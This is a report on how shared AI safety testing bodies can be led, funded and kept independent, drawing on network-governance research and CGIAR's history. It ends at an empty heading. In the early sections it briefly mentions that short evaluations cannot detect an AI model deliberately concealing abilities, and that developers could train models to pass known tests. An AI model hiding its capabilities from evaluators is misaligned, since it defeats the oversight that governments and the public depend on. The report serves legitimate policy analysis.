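# Shared AI safety testing bodies: who leads, who pays and what keeps them independent

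## What a shared testing body does, and three ways to run one

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them before release, for example to see whether a system could help someone break into a computer network. Governments, insurers and business customers depend on the results but cannot easily check them. A shared testing body is an organisation or programme that tests AI systems for several organisations that share the cost. These may be governments, charitable foundations, the developers whose systems are being tested, or a mixture. The body's founders must decide whether it needs a leader who can overrule the members, and how it can accept a developer's money and still publish findings that the developer dislikes. Both questions also arise for a body that sets standards for the companies behind it. They became pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic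 and Google on an AI standards body, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### From a test plan to a published finding

A shared testing body first chooses which version of a system to test, for which risk and by which method. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the evaluator write down these choices before testing starts, along with the system's intended use and the evidence a conclusion would need, and justify any later change. The proposal is for independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside evaluators that a government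 agency or a standalone oversight body licenses or designates, but a shared body would go through the same steps. A written plan makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. It also shows what a finding covers, and somebody has to reassess that finding when the developer deploys a new version.

Evaluators also need access to the model, which for most leading systems only the developer can give. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that evaluators must at least be able to send the system many inputs and read its outputs. Some questions require the model's internal weights, the right to train it further, or a version without its safeguards, since testing the guarded version reveals little about the worst case if the safeguards fail. Because developers fear leaks and theft, Brundage and colleagues suggest secure environments that keep the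 model from leaking out. These would also keep the developer from watching the tests, because a developer that knows the questions can train its next model to pass them. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes over access to a neutral arbitration authority. They would also let an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding material.

Running the tests takes computing power, test questions, scoring software and staff who can repeat a run when a result looks odd. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates this work from test design, since an organisation can contribute questions, translations and analysis to a joint exercise without operating the model.

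Evaluators must then decide what the scores mean. If a model completes a hacking task in three attempts out of ten, they must judge whether that is dangerous and whether more skilful prompting would have raised the success rate to seven in ten. Brundage and colleagues warn that an examination of a few weeks through the developer's ordinary interface can miss abilities that better prompting would reveal, and cannot detect deliberate concealment at all. Kalkar and colleagues would give the developer a set period to fix problems or contest the findings, and pass technical disputes to a panel of evaluators who took no part in the original test.

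They propose publishing results in tiers. The developer and the body that oversees evaluators would receive the full report, as would regulators or courts if the developer has to correct something. Standards bodies would get anonymous findings aggregated across many tests. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations.

### Why organisations share the cost, and why each may leave

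Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors, so organisations that each try to build a testing team compete for the same people. Together they also pay several times for similar work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited examination costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one, lasting several months, $1 million or more, though they call these estimates loose and very uncertain. On those figures, if five governments each commissioned a deeper examination of the same model, they would spend at least $5 million in total on largely the same question, and the developer would have to host five teams.

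Another reason to pool money is that an evaluator that examines several developers can compare them directly and apply lessons from one to the next. Two evaluators with different tasks and scoring rules may produce results that can't be compared. But if one body does all the testing, all the tests share its blind spots. For their most demanding level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues want several audit teams with no shared dependencies. A single body could supply these only by hiring teams that work separately from each other.

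Members may have a reason not to pay for a shared body even when all of them gain from it. If five members split the $30 million annual cost of a body that is worth $10 million a year to each of them, each pays $6 million and comes out $4 million ahead. But a member that leaves saves its $6 million and, if the tests continue and the results stay available, still gets the full $10 million benefit, which is known as free-riding. The remaining four then pay $7.5 million each and come out only $2.5 million ahead. If a second member leaves, the other three pay $10 million each and break even. If a third leaves, the last two would each have to pay $15 million for a $10 million benefit, so the body closes.

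Members are tempted to leave only if the tests would continue without them. Founders can weaken this temptation by making the agreement void unless all five pay, or by withholding confidential results from members that leave, although they cannot withhold public statements. A levy, which is a compulsory or agreed charge on a class of companies, removes the option of leaving if it is legally enforceable. Developers face a similar problem, because a company that submits to testing bears costs that a competitor outside the scheme avoids. Brundage and colleagues fear that partial participation would penalise responsible companies while leaving the public exposed to careless ones. A strong director does not solve this, because she can settle arguments about method but cannot make members stay if they are free to leave.

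### Who signs, who pays and who can dismiss whom

In a consortium of equals, the members sign one agreement with each other. Each member either covers its own part of the work, perhaps by lending staff or computing (an in-kind contribution), or pays into an account they all control. No member can expel another unless the agreement allows it. If the members hire a coordinator, that person works for all of them and has only the powers they agree to give.

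In a prime-and-subcontractor arrangement, the payers sign with one organisation, the prime contractor, which answers for the result and hires and pays the specialists it needs. The payers can dismiss the prime contractor, and the prime contractor can dismiss a subcontractor, but the payers have no contract with the subcontractor and cannot easily remove it if the prime contractor objects. Kalkar and colleagues would allow either subcontractors or a consortium where no single evaluator has all the expertise, provided that one lead organisation stays accountable. Brundage and colleagues likewise want a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit, with subcontractors for fields such as biosafety.

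An independent manager is a separate organisation that neither pays for the testing nor does any of it. The payers put their money in a fund that the manager holds, and the manager chooses, contracts and pays the evaluators. Its contracts look much like a prime contractor's, but it has no testing work to win, whereas a prime contractor does some of the testing itself and so gains or loses when it decides who gets each piece of work. The manager can dismiss an evaluator, but the power to dismiss the manager needs more care, because developers who held it could use it after an unwelcome report. Kalkar and colleagues propose a "fund administrator" that collects money from developers and assigns evaluators to them. They would bar both developers and evaluators from governing it, and would have a publicly accountable body approve its budget and fees.

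These contracts leave much of the leadership question open, because leadership in a testing body is a bundle of decision rights, the written rules on who may decide what. Five of them matter most:

- Method: which systems and risks to test, with what tasks and scoring, and what counts as a failure.
- Budget: how much to spend and how to divide it.
- Staff: whom to hire and dismiss, and which evaluators get the work.
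- Timetable: when tests start, and when the body stops waiting for a late member or developer.
- Publication: what comes out, when, and who may ask for changes.

A body may centralise some of these rights and share the rest. For instance, the members could vote on the annual budget and the list of risks, and let a director choose test methods, hire people and set dates. Under a fixed rule, every report would be released after a certain number of days. The director would be an empowered lead, meaning someone who can settle disputes over method, budget, staff or timetable without every member's consent, even though she would have no say over the total budget. Some rights are of little use alone. A director who sets the timetable but controls no money can announce a deadline but cannot hire a replacement for a member that misses it.

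### Provan and Kenis on when each form works

*Modes of Network Governance*, a 2008 public management paper by Provan and Kenis, distinguishes three ways to govern a network of three or more legally autonomous organisations that pursue a common goal alongside their own. Under shared governance, the members make all the decisions together, with no separate administrative body. Under a lead organisation, one member coordinates the major decisions, as a hospital may do in a network of local health services. A network administrative organisation is a separate body set up only to govern the network, and it provides none of the network's services. Provan and Kenis argue that the best form depends on four conditions.

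| Form | Trust | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for central skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Most members trust each other | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Sparse among members, concentrated on the lead | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Network administrative organisation | Moderate; members monitor the administrator | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

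Trust here refers mainly to how many members trust each other, rather than how strongly they do. A lead organisation can work even when few of them do, because each member deals mainly with the lead. A separate administrator needs somewhat wider trust, because the members have to supervise it together. Agreement on goals follows a similar pattern. A lead can set goals for members who would never agree on them among themselves, though Provan and Kenis doubt that such a network lasts. Central skills are those the network needs as a whole, such as raising money, checking quality and resolving conflicts. It needs them more when the members' tasks depend on each other.

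The number of members matters because it affects how much time and effort joint decisions take. A group of n members has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten members have 45 pairwise links, but only 10 links to a separate centre (or 9 if the centre is one of the ten). Twenty members have 190 pairwise links and 20 links to a separate centre. Provan and Kenis call this growth exponential, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the membership. The count exaggerates the burden, since some pairs have nothing to discuss and one meeting can serve many pairs. Drawing on research on small groups, Provan and Kenis suggest that shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight organisations, though they expect a network with widespread trust to manage more.

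For an AI testing body run by competing developers, the conditions favour different forms. Three or four companies are few enough for shared governance. As rivals, they trust each other little, which favours a lead organisation, but the obvious lead would be one of the competitors. The work needs considerable central skill in secure access, computing and negotiation, which favours a separate administrator. Provan and Kenis predict that a form works less well the more conditions it fails to fit, but they don't say which mismatches matter most.

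Provan and Kenis also describe three tensions that remain whichever form a network chooses. The first is between efficiency and inclusion. Shared governance gives everyone a voice until members tire of meetings and a few end up doing the work, while a lead organisation moves faster but may lose the others' commitment. The second is between legitimacy inside the network and legitimacy outside it. In a testing body, members would have to regard the tests as fair to them and the public would have to believe the results, but a procedure that reassures a developer may look like a favour to outsiders. Shared governance is better for legitimacy among members, and a lead organisation is better for legitimacy outside the network. The third is between flexibility and stability. Shared governance is more flexible, while both centralised forms are more stable. A separate administrator balances the first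 two tensions better, although they expect it to alternate between attending to inside and outside legitimacy, often after a crisis.

Provan and Kenis expect networks to move from shared governance towards more centralised forms and rarely back, and they consider a separate administrator the form least likely to change once it exists. Founders who begin as equals would therefore keep more options than founders who begin with an administrator. Provan and Kenis did not test these propositions, and *Modes of Network Governance Revisited*, a later review of the empirical papers that build on them, still calls for further development and testing.

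Provan and Kenis's forms match the three arrangements unevenly. A consortium of equals is almost purely shared governance, unless the members set up a jointly owned company, because the theory leaves out joint ventures. An independent manager resembles a network administrative organisation, but the more formal administrators Provan and Kenis describe usually have boards drawn from the members, and Kalkar and colleagues would bar developers from the board. The prime contractor fits worst. Provan and Kenis write about members who follow the network's rules voluntarily and whom nobody can command, whereas a prime contractor can withhold payment from a subcontractor. They do count dominant buyers and their suppliers among lead-organisation networks, so a prime contractor partly fits that form, but what they say about winning members' commitment applies less where a contract compels the work.

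A larger gap for this report is that Provan and Kenis, who ask whether a network achieves what its members could not achieve separately, do not consider whether it can judge one of those members honestly.

### Three senses of independence

Financial independence means that nobody with a stake in the result can reward or punish the evaluator through its income. Kalkar and colleagues argue that when developers choose and pay their own evaluators, an evaluator that hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Pooled funding, in which several payers' money goes into one account and is spent under common rules, reduces any single payer's influence. Earmarked funding, which a payer gives for a purpose or recipient it names, preserves that influence. Pooling helps less when all the payers are developers, who may share a preference for lenient tests.

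Meta's Oversight Board, though not an AI testing body, shows how far a legal barrier can limit a funder's control. The board hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta, the owner of Facebook, funds it through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million for six years. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the trust holds the board members' contracts and trustees must consent before one ends, so Meta cannot fire a member on its own. The board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

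Operational independence is the ability to run and repeat tests without the permission of an interested party. It depends on who controls the staff, the computing and the access to the model. In a study of twelve African projects on AI evaluation, Adan and colleagues found that teams which designed their own tests but relied on others for computing, funding or model access never reached more than partial independence. They concede that this result follows partly from their definitions, and twelve cases is a small sample. Even so, a team that tests a company's model on free credits from that company can lose those credits. Time limits also weaken independence. All twelve projects ran on resources that would expire, and a body whose access ends with a project cannot check the next version of the model.

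Publishing independence means that a testing body can report a result without approval from its funders or from the developer being tested. The body can still let the developer correct factual errors or protect trade secrets, as long as the developer cannot remove the finding.

A body can have one kind of independence and lack another. A government may fund a body entirely from taxes, so that it doesn't depend on developers for money, but a developer may still refuse it access to an unreleased model. Another body may run every test on its own machines, but under a contract that lets its funders withhold the report. How the body is run matters most for publication. If its members are equals and must all agree before publishing, any developer among them can block unfavorable results about its own product. Giving the decision to a single lead removes that veto, but a developer that wants to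 suppress a report then has to persuade only the lead.

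## What studies of many collaborations found about leadership

Researchers have compared collaborations that run through a strong centre with looser ones in mental health care, crime prevention, schooling and neighbourhood government. The older studies mostly found that a strong centre worked better. A more recent study, which measured success by pupils' test scores, found the opposite. Like Provan and Kenis's theory, these studies are about whether collaborations achieve their goals, not whether they can judge their own members honestly.

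### Mental health services and Dutch Safety Houses

Much of the case for a central coordinator goes back to *A Preliminary Theory of Interorganizational Network Effectiveness* (Provan and Milward, 1995), which compared the networks of organisations that provided mental health care in only four US cities. Provan and Milward judged each network by how its patients fared, according to samples of patients, their families and their case managers. The most effective network coordinated its services through a central agency. They also linked effectiveness to funding, stability and control by an outside authority.

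Four cities are too few to tell these explanations apart. Four yes-or-no factors (central coordination, good funding, stability and outside control) can combine in 16 ways, and four cities can show at most four. Raab later added four Dutch networks in *Heading towards a Network Theory of Effectiveness* and reported the same pattern, but eight networks leave at least half of the combinations unobserved.

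Raab, Mannak and Cambré (2015), in *Combining structure, governance, and context*, studied a larger sample, 39 Dutch Safety Houses. These are local partnerships in which police, prosecutors, municipalities and care organisations work together to prevent crime. The researchers used qualitative comparative analysis, which groups cases by the conditions present, identifies the combinations of conditions whose cases consistently succeeded, and drops any condition that makes no difference to the result.

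Raab, Mannak and Cambré found two routes to success. In both, the network was at least three years old, highly stable and centrally integrated, meaning that members' contacts ran mainly through a central point. The network also needed either considerable resources or a separate administrative organisation. *Zijn veiligheidshuizen effectief?* (Mannak, Moors and Raab, 2012), an earlier article on the same networks, describes that administrator as a neutral coordinator. Raab, Mannak and Cambré conclude that administrative capacity and money can substitute for each other. If that held for AI testing, a well-funded body could manage without a separate administrator, though it would still need a central point through which members work.

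The researchers studied ten of the 39 Safety Houses in depth, but for the other 29 they relied on interviews with the network managers, who had an interest in making their own networks look good. TASO's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis briefing*, a guide for education researchers, warns that the method requires in-depth knowledge of the cases. The data are also thin, because the five conditions in the result allow 32 combinations, which leaves an average of little more than one network per combination.

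### What each extra member costs

Research projects resemble AI testing more closely than crime prevention does, because specialists from several organisations have to produce one technical result. Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. They measured success by outcomes such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Projects with more universities did less to coordinate their work and had fewer of these outcomes. Of the coordination practices they examined, dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators best predicted better results.

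Their smaller 2005 study, included in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, examines the effects of the number of universities and the number of disciplines separately. It covers 62 collaborations that a National Science Foundation programme supported in 1998 and 1999. Projects with lead researchers from more disciplines reported as many positive outcomes as the others, but those with lead researchers from more universities had significantly worse coordination and reported fewer positive outcomes. Bringing distant researchers together in person reduced these problems only slightly.

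This suggests that the difficulties of a large collaboration come more from organisational boundaries than from mixing specialisms. A testing body that needs a biologist and a computer security expert may therefore do better to hire both than to admit two more member organisations. But the lead researchers in the 2005 study reported their own results, and researchers may look for partners at other universities because a problem is unusually hard.

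Neither study compared projects that had an empowered lead with projects run by equals. The practices that predicted success don't obviously require a lead, since members can write a division of tasks into their agreement and hold regular meetings. A lead matters more when a member fails to do its part and someone has to reassign the work.

### Results that favour shared governance

*Network Effectiveness in Context* (Shumate, Dougherty and colleagues, 2023) studied 26 US networks that try to improve local schooling. A 2021 draft by Shumate and colleagues describes weaknesses in earlier studies that they wanted to avoid. Provan and Milward had not compared their cities with similar communities in the same state, so state policy might explain the differences between the cities. The Safety House study had judged networks against a national target without accounting for regional and economic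 differences.

Shumate and colleagues therefore compared reading scores and graduation rates in each network's school districts with the trend across its state. They adjusted for the share of Black and Hispanic pupils, the share of pupils eligible for subsidised meals, and the number of pupils per teacher. Most networks achieved little by this standard, as results for 18 of the 26 in the draft were indistinguishable from their state's trend.

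They then used a form of qualitative comparative analysis in which a case can partly belong to a category, and found three combinations of conditions associated with success. Two include decentralised governance, one in communities with more resources and the other in a larger network with fewer resources. The third combines shared learning among members, closely aligned services, a smaller network and more resources, regardless of the form of governance. None of the three requires centralised governance. In the draft's analysis of the unsuccessful networks, centralised governance appears in four of six combinations, which cover ten networks.

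The draft study lists a weak or absent lead agency, several competing agendas, loose funding channels and a lack of joint planning as signs of decentralisation, so "decentralised" here doesn't quite mean a consortium of equals. One of the successful networks, Voyage in Wilmington, North Carolina, has 36 members and a central organisation that helps the members' committees and councils rather than directing them. In another, in Grinnell, Iowa, partner organisations run their own reading and after-school programmes with little help from the centre.

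Grinnell's partners can work separately because a delay to a summer course does not hold up an after-school club. A testing body could work the same way if each member examined a different risk on a model that is already public. If all the members need secure access to the same unreleased model in the same few weeks, one member's delay affects everyone, and the Grinnell example is much less useful.

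The school study also has limits. Eight of the networks worked with only some of the schools in a district, but the researchers had to use district-wide scores, so they could have missed real improvements in those schools. Only eight networks beat their state's trend, and in the draft, Voyage is the only example of one of the three successful combinations.

Two other studies count against a simple preference for a strong centre. *Exploring the Determinants of Network Effectiveness* examined 22 neighbourhood networks in Beijing and found that different combinations of conditions worked equally well. A conference version, *What Determines the Effectiveness of Neighborhood Governance Networks?*, reported no support for a positive effect of centralisation. The draft *Management and culture in successful networks* describes a 2016 study by Cristofoli and Markovic, which found that active management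 matters in centralised networks, but that networks without a centre could also succeed if they had formal coordination mechanisms. This fits Cummings and Kiesler's finding about dividing tasks, and suggests that a group of equals may not need a director if it has clear procedures.

### Testing Provan and Kenis's predictions

Researchers have rarely tested the theory as a whole. The review *Modes of Network Governance Revisited* started with 1,357 articles that cite Provan and Kenis and kept 184 empirical studies of whole networks. Only six of these considered all four of the theory's conditions (trust, size, agreement on goals and need for central skills). The few relevant results are mixed. Two studies clearly support the prediction for separate administrators, and a third gives mixed evidence. For lead organisations, one study partly confirms the prediction and another partly contradicts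 it. For shared governance, only one study supports the prediction, partially and only on trust. The reviewers conclude that all eight of Provan and Kenis's propositions have yet to be verified.

Forty-seven of the 184 studies explicitly address effectiveness, and the reviewers report that these link it more often to the two centralised forms, lead organisations and separate administrators, than to shared governance. But researchers have studied the centralised forms far more. Among studies that cover only one form, 12 are about shared governance and 85 are about a centralised form. Three of the 12 and 21 of the 85 address effectiveness, about a quarter of each group. More studies would therefore link effectiveness to central leadership even if both approaches worked equally well.

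The review also found exceptions to Provan and Kenis's expectation that networks become more centralised and rarely go back. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions followed the predicted path, from informal shared governance to a lead organisation and then to a separate administrator. But another network moved from a lead organisation to a mix of lead and shared governance while its members were repairing trust, and a group of organisations planning for sea-level rise began with a central set of actors and became more decentralised. Founders who start with a strong lead may therefore have more room to change course than the theory implies.

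Some networks that the reviewers classed as shared governance had an appointed manager or a steering group. Sorting networks into "equals" and "led" may therefore put two bodies with similar decision rights in different groups. Founders would learn more from research on who controlled the budget, the timetable and the choice of staff, but published comparisons seldom include that detail.

### Why these studies cannot show that leadership causes success

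Collaborations do not receive their structures at random. Suppose a lead makes no difference at all, and that easy projects succeed 80% of the time and hard ones 40%. If members of easy projects usually feel able to work as equals, while members of hard projects usually appoint a lead, 80 invented projects might look like this:

| Structure | Easy projects that succeed | Hard projects that succeed | All projects that succeed |
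|---|---|---|---|
| Equals | 24 of 30 | 4 of 10 | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Lead | 8 of 10 | 12 of 30 | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Groups of equals appear to do better by 20 percentage points, although the success rates within each kind of project are identical. The opposite bias arises if funders give strong leads to the most promising projects, which makes leadership look more useful than it is. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as poverty, but not for those they have missed, such as old quarrels between members.

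*Integration of community-based services for the severely mentally ill*, another comparison of mental health care in four US cities, found that strong financial control by the state favoured networks that ran through a core agency. Such control may also improve care directly, for example by making payments to providers more reliable. Patients would then do better in cities with a core agency even if the agency itself contributed nothing.

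The order of events is often unclear as well. According to the review, 77% of the 184 studies used data from a single period. A successful network may attract money and then hire an administrator, but data from one period won't show which came first. Studies of existing networks may also miss those that have already collapsed. If networks without a central point tend to fail early, studying only the survivors will make shared governance look safer than it is.

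Participants' own ratings can also make leadership and results appear linked when they aren't, because a manager who is proud of a network may describe both favourably. Test scores avoid this problem, and the study that used them found no advantage for centralised governance. But that study also differed from the others in country, sector and definitions, so its measure of success may not be the reason for the different result.

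People can also disagree about what counts as success. Provan and Kenis leave the choice of outcome open because it depends on who is assessing the network. *What Works for Whom?*, a study of Chinese networks from 2016 to 2022, criticizes existing research for neglecting the question "effective for whom?". The founders of a testing body would need a measure that doesn't depend on the members' satisfaction, such as the number of serious flaws that its tests missed and others later found.

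A better test of leadership would introduce it in some places and not in comparable others. A US programme on chronic mental illness came closer to this than the studies above. *Evaluating the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation Program on Chronic Mental Illness* describes the five-year programme, which began in 1986 and was built around a central mental health authority in each of nine cities. In *Local Mental Health Authorities and Service System Change*, Morrissey, Calloway and colleagues (1994) surveyed the nine cities and one comparison site in 1989 and 1991, and found that most of the nine had established the authority.

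Even this programme couldn't isolate the effect of central authority. The *Introduction* to the evaluations says that the foundation did not intend the programme as an experiment to test that effect. The foundation chose cities for their diversity and encouraged each to develop local programmes, so a city's results could reflect its new services as much as its new authority. With only one comparison site, the evaluators also had little way of knowing what would have happened without the programme.

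## CGIAR: agricultural research centres with a common fund

Most of the studies above looked at each network only once. CGIAR, a group of agricultural research centres founded in 1971, has changed its structure several times while keeping largely the same members. Its history shows what happened when its central leadership gained authority and later lost some.

CGIAR takes its name from the initials of the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research. Its current charter (CGIAR, 2026) lists 15 centres, including one for rice, one for potatoes and one for water management. Each is a separate legal entity with its own board and its own agreement with the country that hosts it. Governments, development banks and foundations pay for the research. CGIAR's history shows how much a central leader can do when the members raise most of their money themselves. It cannot show whether a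 body can publish bad news about a company that pays it, because CGIAR does not examine its funders.

### Four routes for the money

A funder can pay for a centre's research in four ways. Three of them go through the CGIAR Trust Fund, whose trustee is the World Bank.

- Window 1 is fully pooled. The funder names neither a programme nor a centre.
- Window 2 is for a research programme that the funder chooses.
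- Window 3 is for a centre that the funder chooses.
- Bilateral funding bypasses the Trust Fund and goes straight to a centre, usually for a specific project.

CGIAR (2021) explained in a paper on its funding rules that Trust Fund money involves two layers of contract. The funder signs with CGIAR's central organisation, which then signs with the centre and is responsible for how the centre uses the money. A bilateral grant involves only the funder and the centre.

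The pooled share is hard to track over time because the published figures measure different things. MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses the international organisations they fund, put CGIAR's 2017 revenue at $840 million, 56% of which passed through the Trust Fund. That figure includes Window 3, so the pooled share was smaller. For 2024, CGIAR (2024) budgeted $383 million for its common programmes and functions, including $308 million of new Window 1 money and $65 million carried over. In its account of that year's results, CGIAR estimated that the research it reported on centrally made up about 40% of the whole by value. For 2025, CGIAR planned on $370 million of pooled money and $780 million from Window 3 and bilateral grants, a pooled share of 32%. Funders cut their support sharply during 2025, so the actual share may differ.

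Roughly a third of the money is therefore pooled, but most funding reaches the centres with a funder's instructions on how to spend it. The United States, for instance, awarded $40 million to CIMMYT, the maize and wheat centre, for work that includes drought-tolerant varieties and early warning of crop diseases. The figures can't show whether the pooled share has risen or fallen since 2017.

### From separate centres to a Consortium

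For almost forty years CGIAR was an informal association. Donors met to discuss priorities, but each donor decided which centres to support, and each centre hired its own scientists and ran its own research. Nobody could move money from one centre to another without persuading the donors concerned.

This worked best while donors gave money without conditions. The World Bank was then giving $50 million a year on those terms, and its evaluators concluded that CGIAR had been a unique instrument of international cooperation (World Bank, 2003). But other money was becoming more restricted. In a commentary on the evaluation, the World Bank listed a sharp fall in unrestricted funds among the threats to CGIAR's future work. The full evaluation, *The CGIAR at 31* (World Bank, 2004), also identified problems that needed a common policy, such as biotechnology, patents and the management of plant genetic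 resources. For example, if two centres license similar plant material on different terms, a company can choose the more generous one.

The centres and funders agreed on a reform in December 2009. In April 2010 the 15 centres set up a Consortium as a joint venture, with a chief executive, while the donors' money went into a separate Fund with its own council. The Consortium made agreements with the Fund Council about what the centres would deliver. It resembled a prime contractor, but its chief executive was supposed to hold the centres to their promises while working for their joint venture.

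In 2016, centres and funders replaced this arrangement, in which two organisations bargained with each other, with a single framework. It has a System Council, in which funders predominate, and a System Organization with a board and an office. According to CGIAR (2016), the new board took over the Consortium Board's functions from 1 July. It still had members from the centres, and Agrinatura's *Two external independent members into CGIAR System Management Board* describes the later appointment of two outsiders alongside them, one as chair. The central office had a clearer relationship with the funders, but the centres kept their staff and their other income.

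### One CGIAR

In November 2019 the System Council unanimously endorsed a much more ambitious plan, called One CGIAR. Like ITER, an international fusion project, CGIAR set out to strengthen its central leadership. The reasoning was that climate change affects food, land and water together, while each centre specialises in part of the problem. According to an independent review for CGIAR (2023), the aims included a sharper mission, unified governance and more pooled funding.

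CGIAR (2020) proposed that a group of about eight to ten people sit on the central board and also hold two thirds of the votes on each centre's board, without a legal merger. The group could then approve a policy centrally and vote it through in each centre, without having to persuade fifteen separate organisations.

According to CGIAR's *Chair's Summary* (2020), the funders' council pressed in June of that year for the common board and an "empowered" executive team to be in place within months. A CGIAR timeline (2023) shows that common members joined 11 boards by November 2020, new global and regional directors took up their posts during 2021, and CGIAR attached centre staff to the directors' groups in November 2021. But it had no single chief executive. *22 in 2022*, a guide by the aid news outlet Devex, describes a transitional team of three, one with the title "convener".

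The leadership soon gave ground. Together with the centres' directors general, it turned the new structure into what CGIAR (2023) calls an integrated matrix, an arrangement in which staff typically answer both to a central group and to the centre that employs them. The board chairs also negotiated an Integration Framework Agreement to settle what integration meant. The CGIAR (2023) agreement binds 12 centres and the System Organization, which signed it in February 2023. As a later summary by CGIAR (2024) makes plain, it protected the centres a good deal:

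- The partnership is not a merger, and each centre remains a separate legal entity.
- The director general is the chief executive of the centre.
- Each centre's board keeps its full legal duties to that centre.
- Employment relations between centres and their staff do not change.

A central director could therefore plan a scientist's work, but the centre's director general still ran the organisation that employed her.

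The parties then asked the consultancy Morrow Sodali to review how the partnership governed itself. A committee considered the consultancy's options and quickly chose to refine the existing model, according to a presentation by CGIAR (2023). In November, CGIAR (2023) issued a memorandum on how to carry out the changes. Under the resulting model, set out by CGIAR (2023), the funders' council appointed a central Integrated Partnership Board and approved the strategy, research portfolio and pooled money. The board checked that centres followed common rules, but it also reported to a General Assembly of the centres. Each centre had to give members of the central board two seats on its board, far short of the two-thirds majority in the 2020 plan.

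### The centres return to the board

The new board lasted less than two years in that form. The centres no longer had members on it, and in November 2025 their General Assembly asked for every centre chair to have a seat. The board preferred to have independent members and only some of the chairs. CGIAR's legal and governance staff compared the two models in a December 2025 paper.

In that paper, CGIAR (2025) argues that a board of centre chairs would no longer have to "sell" its decisions to the centres afterwards, and could replace the General Assembly. But each chair would have a duty to her own centre as well as to the whole partnership, and funders had just cut their contributions, so the board faced choices that would inevitably hurt some centres more than others. A mixed board would have more members free to make those choices, but the chairs left off it might feel unrepresented, and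 the General Assembly would probably have to stay.

Juergen Voegele, who had chaired the council since 2016, acknowledged in CGIAR's *Chair’s Summary* (2025) that the centres did not feel adequately represented. He also described how difficult it was to build trust among organisations that had historically competed. The council's nominations committee suggested a compromise in CGIAR's *NCSC Advisory Note* (2025), under which all the centre chairs would join for up to six months and then choose representatives. Instead, every centre chair has had a permanent right to a seat since 15 June 2026, alongside six independent members.

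The voting rules prevent the chairs from making decisions on their own. If members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs three quarters of all potential votes. The 15 centres have 13 chairs because two pairs of centres share a board, and a chair of two centres has two votes. A full board therefore has 21 votes, 15 of them held by the centres. A decision needs 16, so even when all the centres agree, they need the support of at least one independent member. But any group with six votes can block a decision, so a few centres that stand to lose money could stop a reallocation that everybody else supports.

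The following comparison shows how CGIAR divides rights over jointly funded research now and how it did so in earlier periods. In every period, each centre has made its own arrangements for work it funds from other sources.

| Period | Choice of research | Pooled budget | Scientific staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–2010 | Each centre, with its donors | No common budget; each donor divided its own grants | Each centre |
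| 2010–2016 | Consortium and Fund Council | Fund Council | Each centre |
| 2016–2019 | System Council and central board | System Council | Each centre |
| 2019–2023 | System Council, with new central directors | System Council | Centres employed them; central directors shared in managing them |
| 2023–June 2026 | System Council, with the central board's agreement | System Council, with the central board's agreement | Each centre |
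| Since June 2026 | Central board approves the strategy and the council approves programmes, each with the other's agreement | Council, with the central board's agreement | Each centre |

Rights over timetables and publication changed less. Deadlines came mainly from funding agreements, and centres published their own research. Even the current charter gives the central board no power to approve a scientific paper. Control of strategy and the pooled budget moved back and forth, while the centres kept the staff.

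### Can an executive lead without most of the money?

CGIAR's executive managing director runs the central office, appoints its staff and provides "coordinated leadership" to the partnership. The central board appoints her and can remove her. Neither she nor the board can command a centre's scientists, so their influence over the centres depends largely on money.

Earmarked grants weaken that influence even when nobody breaks a rule. If the board and council move $5 million of pooled money from rice to water management, a donor that prefers rice can restore the rice centre's budget by giving it $5 million directly. If the donor takes that sum out of its Window 1 contribution, the common fund also shrinks by $5 million, so the executive has less to spend on the priority she was trying to promote. The charter forbids the central board from restricting a centre's right to raise money elsewhere.

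The board can penalise a centre that ignores its decisions, but it must first consult the centre's own board and give the centre time to fix the problem. It can then withhold pooled money where the contracts permit, or recommend that the council exclude the centre from future funding. As a last resort, it can end the centre's membership, but only if two thirds of the other centres agree. A centre can also leave by giving a year's notice.

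A threat to withhold money would still be serious. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, two centres that operate together, spent $187.1 million in 2024, according to *Alliance Finances*. Of that, $67.2 million came through CGIAR's common programmes and $112.3 million from bilateral and Window 3 projects. Their reserves would cover 110 days of spending, or about $56 million at the average daily rate, so reserves alone couldn't replace a full year of common money. But a penalty that large would also stop research the executive wants done, so it is a poor tool for an ordinary dispute over who leads a project or when a report is due.

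Pooled money is more useful for work that no centre would pay for alone. In CGIAR's *Chair's Summary* (2026), Renaud Seligmann, Voegele's successor, gives the example of sequencing the DNA of the 700,000 samples in the centres' genebanks and using AI to find useful traits. The council also concluded that setting priorities requires flexible funding and that Window 1 remains central. Contracts can also bring some bilateral projects into the common research portfolio, but matching an existing project to a common goal gives the executive less control than choosing the project in the first place.

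So CGIAR's executive can lead the common programme but not the centres. Giving her a stronger title would change little unless she also gained money or authority over staff. The reason for the earmarking is less clear. Donors may distrust the central leadership, or they may want results they can trace to their own grants, and a stronger executive would help only with the distrust. An AI testing body would face the same limit if developers put a third of their testing money into a common account and spent the rest on evaluators they chose. Its director could choose a demanding test, but a developer could still publish results from an easier one it had paid for separately.

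### Why some centres stayed out

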